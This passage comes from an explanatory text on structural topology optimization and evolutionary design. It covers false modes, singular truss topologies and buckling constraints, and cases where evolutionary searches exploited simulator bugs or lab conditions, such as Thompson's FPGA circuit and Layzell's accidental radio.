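The new limits also brought back Sigmund's superfluous patches. Strict stress limits tend to produce slender structures that don't use the whole material allowance, so the dilated version could again contain extra material without penalty. Assis da Silva and colleagues changed the objective to penalize that material. The optimizer then sometimes removed everything early in the search, because an empty plate uses no material and has no stress. They also had to require a minimum amount of material.

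With these repairs, the inverter's worst output rose from 1.144 without the material penalty to 1.236 with a penalty weight of 2. At a weight of 4 it fell to 1.211, as saving material began to take priority over movement.

Assis da Silva and colleagues checked the designs by tracing their outlines and simulating them again on meshes that followed the edges. The peak stress exceeded its limit by up to 14%, with the largest excess in the dilated gripper. Optimizing on a finer mesh reduced that excess to about 10%, so an engineer would still need a safety margin.

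### Taking the limits from the manufacturing process

The filter radius and range of thresholds need not be guesses, because the filter and projection match real steps of electron-beam lithography, as explained earlier. If the beam delivers a charge $D(y)$ at each point $y$, the light-sensitive layer's electron-sensitive equivalent, called the resist, receives the energy

$$E(x)=\int F(x-y)\,D(y)\,dy .$$

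$F$ describes how far the electrons spread, both on their way in and after bouncing back from the material underneath. The equation is the same as the density filter's, with measured scattering in place of the cone-shaped weights. In one common type of resist, the solvent removes every point where $E$ exceeds a threshold, which shifts with the temperature and the strength of the solvent. A manufacturer who measures these variations knows which eroded and dilated versions to test.

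Modelling the manufacturing process also replaces a separate correction step. *On the similarities between micro/nano lithography and topology optimization projection methods* (Jansen, Lazarov and colleagues, 2013) explains that manufacturers cannot use a designer's blueprint directly, because exposure rounds off sharp corners and closely spaced features affect each other. If the optimizer simulates the exposure, it can choose a beam pattern that allows for these effects.

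Zhou, Lazarov and Sigmund did the same for optical lithography in *Topology optimization for optical projection lithography with manufacturing uncertainties*. Their masks can go straight to manufacturing. The match is less direct in this case, because the light's intensity depends on the square of the filtered field and every point of the mask must be either open or closed.

### Designing for a missing part

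An eroded version has a small error along every edge. Fail-safe design instead considers a large failure in one place. The engineer scores the intact structure and then scores it again with each part removed in turn, and the optimizer minimizes the worst compliance:

$$\min_x\;\max\{c_0(x),c_1(x),\dots,c_N(x)\}.$$

Here $c_0$ is the compliance of the intact structure and $c_i$ its compliance without part $i$. Each step needs $N+1$ simulations.

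Suppose $n$ equal parallel bars carry a load in tension. With a fixed total amount of steel, the intact compliance is the same for any $n$. Losing one bar multiplies the compliance by $n/(n-1)$, which is 2 for two bars and about 1.11 for ten. If there is only one bar, losing it leaves nothing to carry the load. Many thin bars therefore get a better fail-safe score than one thick bar. Lazarov and colleagues mention that designing for local damage can limit the thickness of members.

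But the score keeps improving as $n$ grows, so the problem has no best design unless the engineer sets a minimum bar size. In topology optimization, the parts also don't exist until the optimizer forms them, so the engineer can instead remove a patch of fixed size at many positions. A bundle of thin bars then gives little protection if one patch can cover all of them.

A backup load path reduces the intact stiffness when it uses material less efficiently than the main path. Suppose an engineer has one unit of material to divide between two routes. Each unit of material adds 1 unit of stiffness on the direct route but only 0.25 on the detour, and damage may destroy either route. Without damage, the best design puts all the material on the direct route and has a stiffness of 1. Maximizing the worst-case stiffness after damage puts only 20% there, which leaves a stiffness of 0.2 whichever route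 fails but lowers the intact stiffness to 0.4. If the engineer needs a stiffness of only 0.1 after damage, 60% of the material can stay on the direct route, and the intact stiffness is 0.7.

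## Limits on stress, vibration and buckling, and how they mislead the optimizer

A design with minimum compliance may still break, resonate or buckle, because the standard problem does not limit stress, vibration or buckling. Adding these limits can have side effects. Stress limits sometimes led Assis da Silva and colleagues' optimizer to remove all the material, which an engineer would spot at once. Other side effects are harder to recognize because the result looks like an ordinary structure.

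### Bars that stress limits keep in place

The classic case is a truss, a frame of straight bars joined at their ends. In 1960 Schmit searched for the lightest three-bar truss that could carry any of three alternative loads, with a different permissible stress for each bar. His result weighed 15.985. Rozvany (2001), in *On design-dependent constraints and singular topologies*, recounts how Sved and Ginos removed one bar in 1968 and reduced the weight to 12.814. Schmit's truss was therefore about 25% heavier than necessary, even though his search allowed any bar to be arbitrarily thin.

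The search stopped early because a thin bar's stress depends mostly on the thicker bars around it, which determine how far its ends move apart. Making the thin bar thinner reduces the force it carries but hardly changes how much it stretches, so its stress stays nearly the same. If that stress is above the limit, the design breaks the rules at every thickness except zero, where the bar no longer exists and its limit no longer applies. The simulation makes no error here, unlike at a point hinge, where the calculated stress is too low.

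In an example that Rozvany and Birker published in 1994, bars run from a vertical wall to a single hanging load, and the stress in each must lie between $-\tfrac13$ (compression) and 1 (tension). The lightest truss has two bars, at 30 and 60 degrees to the vertical, and weighs 3.464. Suppose the optimizer can also use a third bar, rising from the load to the wall at 30 degrees to the horizontal. As this bar's thickness approaches zero, the other two stretch it to a stress of $\tfrac43$, a third above the limit. A traditional design rule multiplies each bar's area by the ratio of its stress to the permissible stress, so it makes the useless bar about a third thicker at every step while that bar is thin.

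Kirsch, in *On singular topologies in optimum structural design*, traced such cases mainly to stress limits. If each truss is represented as a point whose coordinates are the areas of its bars, the allowed designs form a solid region with a strip of zero width attached. Along the strip, one bar's area is exactly zero, and the best design lies there. In Kirsch's two-variable example, the design where the strip meets the main region is 50% heavier than the best design in the main region. To reach the best design overall, a gradual search would have to accept this extra weight and then move exactly along the strip.

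### Relaxing the stress limit

Cheng suggested in 1995 multiplying the limit by the bar's area, so that a missing bar satisfies it automatically. The strip was then part of the same formula, but it still had no width. Two years later Cheng and Guo widened it by adding a small positive number $\varepsilon$:

$$(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma_i)\,A_i\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \sigma_i\le\bar\sigma_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{A_i}.$$

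Here $\sigma_i$ is the stress in bar $i$, $\bar\sigma_i$ the permissible stress and $A_i$ the area. The relaxed limit allows more stress in thinner bars. In Rozvany and Birker's truss, the third bar exceeds its original limit by about $\tfrac13$, so it satisfies the relaxed limit once its area is below about $3\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, the search can shrink the bar's area from 0.09 to zero. The program then lowers $\varepsilon$ in stages to bring the limits on the remaining bars back to their true values.

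If the program stops too early, some bars remain overloaded. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, a bar with an area of 0.1 may have a stress of 1.3 when the engineer set the limit at 1. Relaxation can also miss the global optimum. Rozvany cites a demonstration of this by Svanberg and Stolpe, and the thesis *Topology Optimization with Stress Constraints* found the same in a small example of the kind that arises with densities. Even the best solution of the relaxed problem may not approach the true optimum as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

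Grey cells have the same problem as thin bars, because the solid material around a nearly empty cell still strains it. *Stress-constrained topology optimization of lattice-like structures using component-wise reduced order models* (2022) handles this by scaling down a cell's calculated stress as its density falls. Verbart, Langelaar and van Keulen instead combine all the stress limits into one function that also widens the allowed region, so they don't need a separate $\varepsilon$.

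Trusses with such limits are still hard to optimize. *A Flow-based Method for Problems with Vanishing Constraints* (2026) warns against starting with every bar at zero area, because the search then keeps many of them at zero. Starting with all the bars present works better. In *Constraint Qualifications and Gradient Flows for Block Vanishing Constraint Problems* (2026), a standard solver took more than 2,000 iterations on each of two truss problems.

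A thin bar that is exactly at its stress limit while carrying very little force is suspect. The direct test is to delete it, optimize the rest again and compare the weights. Testing every combination of bars this way is impractical, because $n$ bars have $2^n$ combinations. For trusses, exact theory offers a better indicator, a second strain field that measures whether a bar would be worth its weight. In Rozvany and Birker's truss, this second strain must equal 1 in an optimal tension bar, but it is 0 in the third bar. Rozvany says that resizing bars by their actual stress is the wrong approach.

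### False vibrations in nearly empty material

A structure vibrates strongly when something shakes it at one of its natural frequencies. Each natural frequency has its own pattern of movement, called a mode. Engineers often try to raise the lowest natural frequency above any frequency an engine or motor will produce. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the natural frequency is $\omega=\sqrt{k/m}$.

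Under the SIMP rule with $p=3$, a cell's stiffness falls as $\rho^3$, but its mass falls only as $\rho$. A patch of density $\rho$ therefore has the frequency

$$\omega(\rho)=\omega_{\text{solid}}\sqrt{\frac{\rho^{3}}{\rho}}=\rho\,\omega_{\text{solid}} .$$

At density 0.1, a patch of material vibrates at a tenth of the frequency it would have if solid. At 0.001, a common minimum density, it vibrates at a thousandth. The finished part will have a hole there, so this vibration won't exist. But the optimizer's objective is to raise the lowest frequency in the simulation, which now comes from that patch.

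*Maximization of eigenvalues using topology optimization* (Pedersen, 2000) deals with these false modes in the design of plates for microscopic devices, including the probe of an atomic force microscope. A companion paper, *On Design of a Backplate used in a Hearing Aid*, warns that low-density areas need special attention unless the task is to reinforce an existing plate. That plate leaves some solid material everywhere, so no region can become nearly empty.

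*Topological design of freely vibrating continuum structures* (Du and Olhoff, 2007) describes Pedersen's correction, which makes stiffness proportional to density in nearly empty cells. If the correction applies below a density of 0.1, the stiffness there is $\rho/100$, which matches $\rho^3$ at 0.1. Stiffness and mass then fall in proportion, so the frequency stays at a tenth of the solid value however empty the cell becomes.

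Du and Olhoff changed the mass instead, following Tcherniak. Below density 0.1 they made it proportional to $\rho^6$, so a cell at the threshold vibrates at about 32 times the frequency of solid material. This makes the mass jump by a factor of 100,000 at the threshold, but two smoother versions of the formula gave almost the same final designs. Cells just above 0.1 still vibrate far too slowly under either correction, so both rely on the search leaving few such cells. *A cluster mean approach for topology optimization of natural frequencies and bandgaps* (2025) still uses an extra mass penalty of this kind.

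A plot of the mode usually reveals the fault. In *Explicit design optimization of air rudders for maximizing stiffness and fundamental frequency* (2024), one layout had a lowest frequency of 13.2 Hz, compared with 217 Hz for the original rudder, and all the movement was in one small area. Penalizing the density removed the false mode. As a further check, removing every stiffener thinner than 4 mm from a design barely changed its frequency, so the thin material had not determined the result.

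Sudden drops in the score are another sign. *Dissipation Dilution-Driven Topology Optimization for Maximizing the Q Factor of Nanomechanical Resonators* (2024) reports them for tiny vibrating plates whose void regions were under compression. The program used the robust formulation, so when a false mode gave one version of the design the worst score, the optimizer adjusted the design in response to that mode and could end up in a poor local optimum.

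### A heavy load with nothing under it

Correcting the cells doesn't help if the vibrating mass lies outside the design. In *Topology optimization of shipboard components for Navy shock certification*, Aguiló (2026) designed a frame that holds equipment on a warship and must survive underwater explosions. Stiffness and mass followed the same power of density, so their ratio stayed constant in every cell. But the objective was to use as little material as possible, and the equipment's weight was fixed. An optimizer can therefore remove the material under the equipment, leaving a heavy mass with almost no support and a lowest frequency near zero. Aguiló prevented this by setting a minimum frequency, which the US Navy's rules do not require.

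As a side effect, that limit brought the two lowest modes of every optimum together at the minimum frequency. When two modes share a frequency, any mixture of them is also a mode, and the solver picks a pair arbitrarily. The Navy's shock score adds the largest modal response to the square root of the sum of the squares of the others, so it depends on which pair the solver picked. The same frame could get scores that differed by a factor of up to $\sqrt2$, and the result switched back and forth between pass and fail.

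Aguiló then added a lower limit on the average of the two lowest squared frequencies, which is the same whichever pair the solver picks. This kept the modes apart, and the shock response settled at no more than about 0.5% above the permitted value. The frame filled less than two percentage points more of the available space. By comparison, a frame of nearly the same mass, optimized only for stiffness, had a shock response 2.75 times the permitted value and a lowest frequency of 5.2 Hz, too low for the Navy's procedure to assess.

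### Slender bars and false buckling

A slender bar under compression can suddenly bow sideways, or buckle, well before its material would fail. Compliance takes no account of this. If an engineer splits a compressed bar of thickness $t$ into $n$ parallel bars of thickness $t/n$, the stiffness along the bars is unchanged. In a flat plate, though, resistance to bending grows with the cube of thickness, so the total buckling load falls to

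$$n\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{3}=\frac{1}{n^{2}}$$

of its original value. Ten thin bars are as stiff as one thick bar but buckle at a hundredth of the load. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) observes that designs optimized for stiffness or mass often contain many thin bars, especially on fine meshes or with little material.

To prevent buckling, the engineer can require a minimum load factor, the number by which the working load can be multiplied before the structure buckles. The usual calculation solves

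$$\left[K+\lambda K_\sigma\right]\varphi=0 .$$

$K_\sigma$ describes how the stresses in the loaded structure stiffen or soften it. The lowest $\lambda$ is the load factor, and $\varphi$ is the shape in which the structure buckles.

Nearly empty cells cause false modes in buckling analysis too, if their stiffness falls faster than the softening effect of their stress. Ferrari and Sigmund (2018), in *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints*, kept the tiny stiffness of void cells but removed their softening effect. They also checked where each mode stored its strain energy, to discard any mode confined to low-density regions, but none appeared in their tests. *Finite Strain Topology Optimization with Nonlinear Stability Constraints* (2023) deliberately produced false modes by surrounding a column with void cells. A correction to the low-density cells then brought the buckling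 loads back almost exactly to those of the column alone.

Some local modes are real, because a thin solid bar inside a larger frame can buckle by itself. The method in the 2019 paper ignores these modes by design while the optimizer works on the stability of the whole structure. That is reasonable for a preliminary design, but someone then has to find the weak bars and thicken them.

The four-node cells that produce checkerboards can fail to reveal such bars. Ferrari and Sigmund found that, on a mesh of 10 by 4 cells, these cells overestimated the buckling load of a simple column by almost 50%. An improved four-node cell, which can bend more realistically, was within 1%. On finished designs, the two kinds of cell gave load factors less than 1% apart, but the buckling modes differed. In one design, the analysis with the improved cells showed the failure in a single thin bar, while the analysis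 with the ordinary cells showed almost no strain there. Comparing only the load factors would not have revealed the weak bar.

### Buckling loads that coincide

Ferrari and Sigmund's test structure was a plate with a downward load at its right edge and enough material to fill a fifth of it. Optimized for stiffness alone, it became two equal bars, the upper one in tension and the lower one in compression. As they raised the required load factor, the upper bar became thinner and the lower one spread into a wide truss. The table gives the compliance relative to a plate of uniform density and compares the higher buckling loads with the lowest.

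| Required load factor | Compliance | Second load ÷ lowest | Third ÷ lowest | Sixth ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 2.70 | 4.50 | 8.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.573 | 1.54 | 2.91 | 4.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.624 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.756 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| 2.0 | 0.973 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

A load factor of 1 raised the compliance by 12%, and a factor of 2 raised it by 75%. Part of the second increase came from a poor local optimum, since the increase fell to 66% when the optimizer started from the design for a factor of 1.

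The buckling loads bunch together because the optimizer removes material wherever it isn't needed. It raises the lowest buckling load until it meets the next one, and then has to keep both high. Ferrari and Sigmund required a gap of 1% between successive loads, because loads that coincide have no single derivative for the optimizer to use. Without that rule, the ratios of 1.01 would probably be 1. A common alternative is to combine all the loads into one smooth function, as the program in *Topology Optimization with linearized buckling criteria in 250 lines of Matlab* (2021) does.

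These methods solve the computing problem, but coinciding loads can also be physically dangerous. Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt, who studied the stability of structures, warned in the 1970s that optimizing until several modes buckle together can make a structure very sensitive to small flaws. A simple energy model shows how. Let $b$ be the size of the first buckling movement, which starts at load $\lambda_1$, and $a$ the size of the second, which starts at $\lambda_2$:

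$$V=\tfrac12(\lambda_1-\lambda)\,b^2+\tfrac12(\lambda_2-\lambda)\,a^2+\tfrac14\,q\,b^4+c\,a\,b^2 .$$

A positive $q$ means that the first movement alone meets growing resistance, so the structure can carry more than $\lambda_1$ after it begins to bow. The number $c$ measures how strongly one movement drives the other. For a given $b$, the energy is lowest at $a=-cb^2/(\lambda_2-\lambda)$, which leaves

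$$V=\tfrac12(\lambda_1-\lambda)\,b^2+\left[\frac q4-\frac{c^2}{2(\lambda_2-\lambda)}\right]b^4 .$$

When the loads are far apart, the bracket is positive and the structure bows gradually. Near $\lambda=\lambda_1$, the bracket turns negative once the gap $\lambda_2-\lambda_1$ is smaller than $2c^2/q$. The structure then loses strength as soon as it starts to buckle, and a slight initial bend makes it collapse below $\lambda_1$. If the two loads coincide exactly, the loss of strength from the worst-shaped flaw grows with the square root of the flaw's size, so making the part a hundred times more accurately reduces the loss only tenfold. If $c$ is zero, coinciding loads do no harm.

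The linearized calculation can't distinguish these cases, because it finds where a perfect structure starts to buckle and contains neither $q$ nor $c$. Ferrari and Sigmund acknowledge that in nearly all cases engineers should estimate buckling with a nonlinear simulation. They use the linearized version because it takes much less computing time and is simple to program.

The warning sign is several load factors within a few percent of the lowest. An engineer who sees this can bend the design slightly into the shape of each of the corresponding buckling modes, and of combinations of them, and run a nonlinear simulation to find the load at which it collapses. If that load is well below the calculated buckling load, the engineer can require a wider gap between the buckling loads or include the bent versions in a robust formulation. Both options usually reduce stiffness or require more material.

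## Evolutionary design in simulators and on real hardware

Most of the optimizers described so far follow derivatives that engineers work out from the model's equations. They can exploit errors in those equations, as they do when they produce checkerboards. Evolutionary search compares only candidates' scores, so it can also exploit flaws outside the equations, such as a number too large for the computer to store or a stray signal in the laboratory.

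A flaw helps the search only if random changes can produce a design that triggers it, and only if triggering it raises the score. Even an obscure flaw is likely to turn up in a long search. Suppose one random variant in 100,000 triggers a certain bug. The chance that at least one of 250,000 independent variants does so is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-5}\right)^{250{,}000}\approx 0.92 .$$

Selection then copies the variant that triggered it. Real variants descend from one another, so this is only a rough guide.

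### Collected cases and their limits

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of the stories, first in 2018 and then in a journal in 2020. They sort the stories into four types: fitness functions that did not match what the researcher wanted, searches that exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware, results that exceeded expectations, and results that resemble solutions in nature. Degenerate designs come mainly from the first two types.

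One team evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as designs an earlier study had identified as probably optimal. The system met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes an aircraft after its hook catches a cable on a carrier. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics simulator. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated almost no stress on the aircraft and gave a perfect score.

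William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model to score each arrangement. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues class this as a misspecified fitness function, but it is equally an error in the evaluator.

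These stories show that such flaws occur in many kinds of software, but not how often. People with a good story were more likely to reply, and the organizers then picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the projects in which nothing went wrong, and flaws that no one noticed are also missing. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the intended and the actual objective is probably the most common source of surprise in the field, but this is a judgement from experience.

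### A circuit that used more than its wiring

An engineer can avoid simulator errors by testing every candidate on real hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first experiment to do this with a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells and connections that software can reconfigure. Thompson used a corner of the chip measuring 10 by 10 cells and encoded each circuit in 1,800 bits, 18 per cell.

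The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

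To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. With $i_t$ for the total in burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ for the two sets of bursts,

$$\text{fitness}\;\propto\;\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t\;-\;k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right| .$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by less than 1%. When they were equal, the search got stuck on a useless circuit that connected the input directly to the output. This circuit earned a small score because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so Thompson adjusted the constants until the circuit scored zero. Earlier experiments had checked only whether the output was above or below the chip's logic threshold, and they failed because the score did not reward small improvements.

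The program kept 50 circuits and ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks at five seconds per test. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, though occasional spikes remained until about generation 4,100. Some of the intermediate waveforms would have seemed absurd to a digital designer, because the cells were working as analogue amplifiers instead of logic gates.

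Thompson then used a program to find which cells the circuit needed. It held one randomly chosen cell at a constant value, retested the circuit, and kept the change only if performance did not drop. Repeating this left 32 needed cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. Holding one such cell in the top left corner had only a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay. Another, in the bottom right, was essential. Its own output went nowhere, but two active connections ran through it. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

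The circuit kept time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C-wide range of temperatures that had occurred during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb, the output for the faster tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the slower tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

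Thompson thought the circuit might fail on another chip of the same model, since no two chips are exactly alike. The published test was milder and used a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations performance had fully recovered.

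This was a good design for a laboratory with one chip at a steady temperature, but it would probably have been a degenerate one for a manufacturer who wanted to load the same 1,800 bits into thousands of chips, because the specification did not mention other chips. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, which resembles scoring thinner and thicker versions of a mechanism. He warned that this might not work, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

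### An oscillator that received radio

Layzell later built a board on which software could connect transistors in almost any arrangement, and tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal by itself. The target frequency was 25 kHz. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the resulting circuits, which had ten transistors and no capacitors.

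Ten randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise:

$$\text{fitness}=\begin{cases}a+k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\bigr), & f>60\text{ Hz}\\[2mm] a, & f\le 60\text{ Hz.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the output's average strength, $f$ its average frequency, $k$ a constant, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over about 2 milliseconds. The 60 Hz lower limit kept the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply from counting as oscillation.

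Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but showed only a weak, rapidly changing signal on an oscilloscope. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and these waves stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds of the test. Copper tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial. Layzell had anticipated interference from the mains but not from the computers.

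Even the true oscillators depended on their surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the circuit restarted them, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the program set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope as a connection to ground and failed without it. Layzell confirmed this in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a resistor.

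A search in a simulator can use only the effects that the program calculates, correctly or not, while a search on a test bench can use anything that influences the circuit, including the instrument that measures it. Testing on real hardware therefore removes simulation errors but makes the bench's particular conditions part of the specification. Bird and Layzell see an opportunity in this, since a search in a simulator could not have produced a radio receiver unless the programmer had included radio waves. They accept that circuits that exploit such conditions don't always work elsewhere.

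### An antenna good enough to fly

Evolutionary search in a simulator has also produced hardware that passed independent tests. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which flew three small satellites, each weighing about 25 kilograms with fuel. The mission's antenna requirements were unusually demanding.

The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide. Between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, in every direction around it, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions (a gain of 0 decibels). Its standing wave ratio, which is 1 if the antenna reflects no power back towards the transmitter and rises as it reflects more, had to stay below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency.

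*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the team used two evolutionary algorithms, with different antenna representations and fitness functions, and built the best antenna from each. While those antennas were still undergoing flight qualification tests, NASA changed the mission's requirements. The satellites would fly in a much lower orbit, and the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels within 40 degrees of its axis.

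The first evolved design had four identical arms, and because of this symmetry it sent no signal straight along the axis. Linden and colleagues switched to a single arm and ruled out branching wires, which had proved difficult to make accurately. The search minimized the product of three terms, which measured the standing wave ratio, the shortfall in gain, and the unevenness of the gain around the axis. The third term was included because the satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions per minute. In the region where the mission required a gain of 0 decibels, the target was 2 decibels, to leave a margin for differences between the simulation and the finished part. Lowering the standing wave ratio below 1.1 earned no further reward.

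The new antenna, an oddly bent wire, took less than a month to evolve and build. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tested it in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio reflections, and confirmed that it met the requirements. It launched on March 22, 2006, and Linden and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

They also compared evolved antennas with a contractor's conventional design on a mock-up of the satellite. Two conventional antennas were 38% efficient, one of each kind 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The measured patterns they show with this comparison come from a different evolved antenna than the one that flew, so the efficiency figures may not apply to the flown antenna. The launch shows only that NASA accepted the antenna, not how well it worked in orbit.

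The search was limited to wires that a workshop could make, the score included a safety margin, and the final test did not depend on the simulator. We can't tell from one success which of these precautions mattered most.

### Randomizing what the design should not use

Robot controllers are harder to simulate because the robot touches, sees and moves through a complicated world. Testing them on real robots is slow. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed that a crude simulation is good enough if the search cannot rely on the simulation's crude parts.

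The programmer first lists the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task, and models them roughly. The rest of the simulation only fills gaps, and the program changes it at random between trials, so a controller that depends on it will score unreliably. The program also varies the modelled interactions by about as much as the model might be wrong. A controller that still scores well in every trial should tolerate the difference between the model and the real robot.

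The changes have to happen between trials, because controllers can rely on noise that takes the same form throughout every trial. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added more noise than the real robot had, and the search produced controllers that used the extra noise and failed on the robot.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation had about 300 lines of code and used two separate straight corridors instead of a T-junction. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it to the middle of the second. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Whenever the sensors faced that part of the wall, the program gave them high, low or random readings, depending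 on the trial.

The program also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 cm, its length between 40 and 60 cm, the length of the lit section between 2 and 12 cm, and the robot's starting angle by up to 22.5 degrees either way. It also altered the robot's steering and the sensors' response.

The light also changed sides, which the scoring made necessary. A controller's score was the distance it travelled plus 100 points for a correct turn, averaged over ten trials. If the light were always on the left, a controller that always turned left would earn the full bonus without using the light. With the light on each side half the time, that controller averages only 50 bonus points, while one that remembers which side the light was on averages 100.

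Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment without such variation, in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The program always presented the two alternately, so the search produced networks that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

Jakobi's search took about 1,000 generations and four hours on a workstation. The same tests on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then ran an evolved controller on the real Khepera robot 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and it turned the correct way every time. The 11 cm corridor was narrower than any in the simulation.

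A second experiment allows a comparison with evolution on real hardware. Other researchers at Sussex had spent about 36 hours evolving controllers on a real robot, which used a camera to steer towards a white triangle rather than a white square. The best controllers were about 80% reliable, but only under certain lighting. They failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds, and failed completely under flashing lamps.

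Jakobi's simulation made only weak assumptions about what the camera would see. On a scale from 0 to 15, a point on the black wall could have any brightness from 0 to 13, a point on either white shape could have 14 or 15, and a point on the floor or ceiling could have any value. How the values changed within those ranges also varied between trials. Jakobi reports that the resulting controllers were extremely robust on the real robot under the flashing lamps. The comparison is imperfect because Jakobi had to use a different type of controller after the original type repeatedly failed to evolve in this simulation.

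That failure illustrates the method's main drawback, which is that the search finds nothing if there is too much variation for any controller to handle. Jakobi also warns that the gap-filling features can be hard to spot, and a programmer cannot randomize a feature they have not noticed. The method also prevents the search from using helpful effects that nobody thought to model. Jakobi cites Thompson's chip as a "beautiful example" of evolution exploiting such effects.

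### Scoring how far to trust the simulation

An engineer can measure where a simulator is wrong instead of randomizing its doubtful parts. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) introduces the transferability approach, which makes the search take the simulator's limits into account. Its central element is a function that takes a description of a candidate and scores how well simulation and reality agree on it.

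Measuring that agreement directly would mean testing every candidate on the robot. The program instead tests a few, records the difference between simulated and real behaviour, and uses those results to estimate the difference for the rest. If $F_{\text{sim}}(x)$ is candidate $x$'s score in the simulator and $\hat D(x)$ the estimated difference, the search looks for candidates that do well on both

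$$\max_x F_{\text{sim}}(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_x \hat D(x).$$

The search needs both objectives, a high simulated score and a small difference between simulated and real behavior. A robot that never moves behaves identically in the simulator and on the floor, so minimizing the difference alone would reward doing nothing. Maximizing the simulated score alone would again favor gaits that work only in the simulator. The search therefore produces a range of compromises, and the engineer can choose, for example, a slightly slower gait that the simulator is likely to predict correctly.

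In a longer study from 2013, the same three researchers tried this on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walking robot. For each, they found controllers that performed well in reality after only about ten experiments on the physical robot.

The method assumes that candidates with similar descriptions have similar simulation errors. Where that is false, $\hat D$ can be too low, and a search that minimizes $\hat D$ will tend to find those candidates, just as it finds errors in the simulator. An engineer should therefore test the final choice on the robot and use the result to update the estimate if the two differ. Testing is easy for a controller, which the engineer can load onto an existing robot, but a new body has to be built first.

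## Evolving a robot's body together with its controller

Co-design lets an optimizer change a robot's body as well as the controller that moves it. This is useful because no controller can make a short arm reach a distant shelf, but it also makes the goal harder to specify. An engineer who wants walking or jumping usually measures distance or height, and a body can sometimes achieve either through its shape alone, without walking or jumping.

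### Two searches, one inside the other

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, a survey of more than a hundred studies, describe co-design as two nested searches. The outer search chooses a body $\omega$, and the inner search looks for the best controller $\pi$ for that body:

$$\omega^*=\arg\max_{\omega}\,R(\pi^*_{\omega},\omega),\qquad \pi^*_{\omega}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,R(\pi,\omega).$$

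Both searches use the same score $R$, such as the distance travelled, which does not separate the body's contribution from the controller's.

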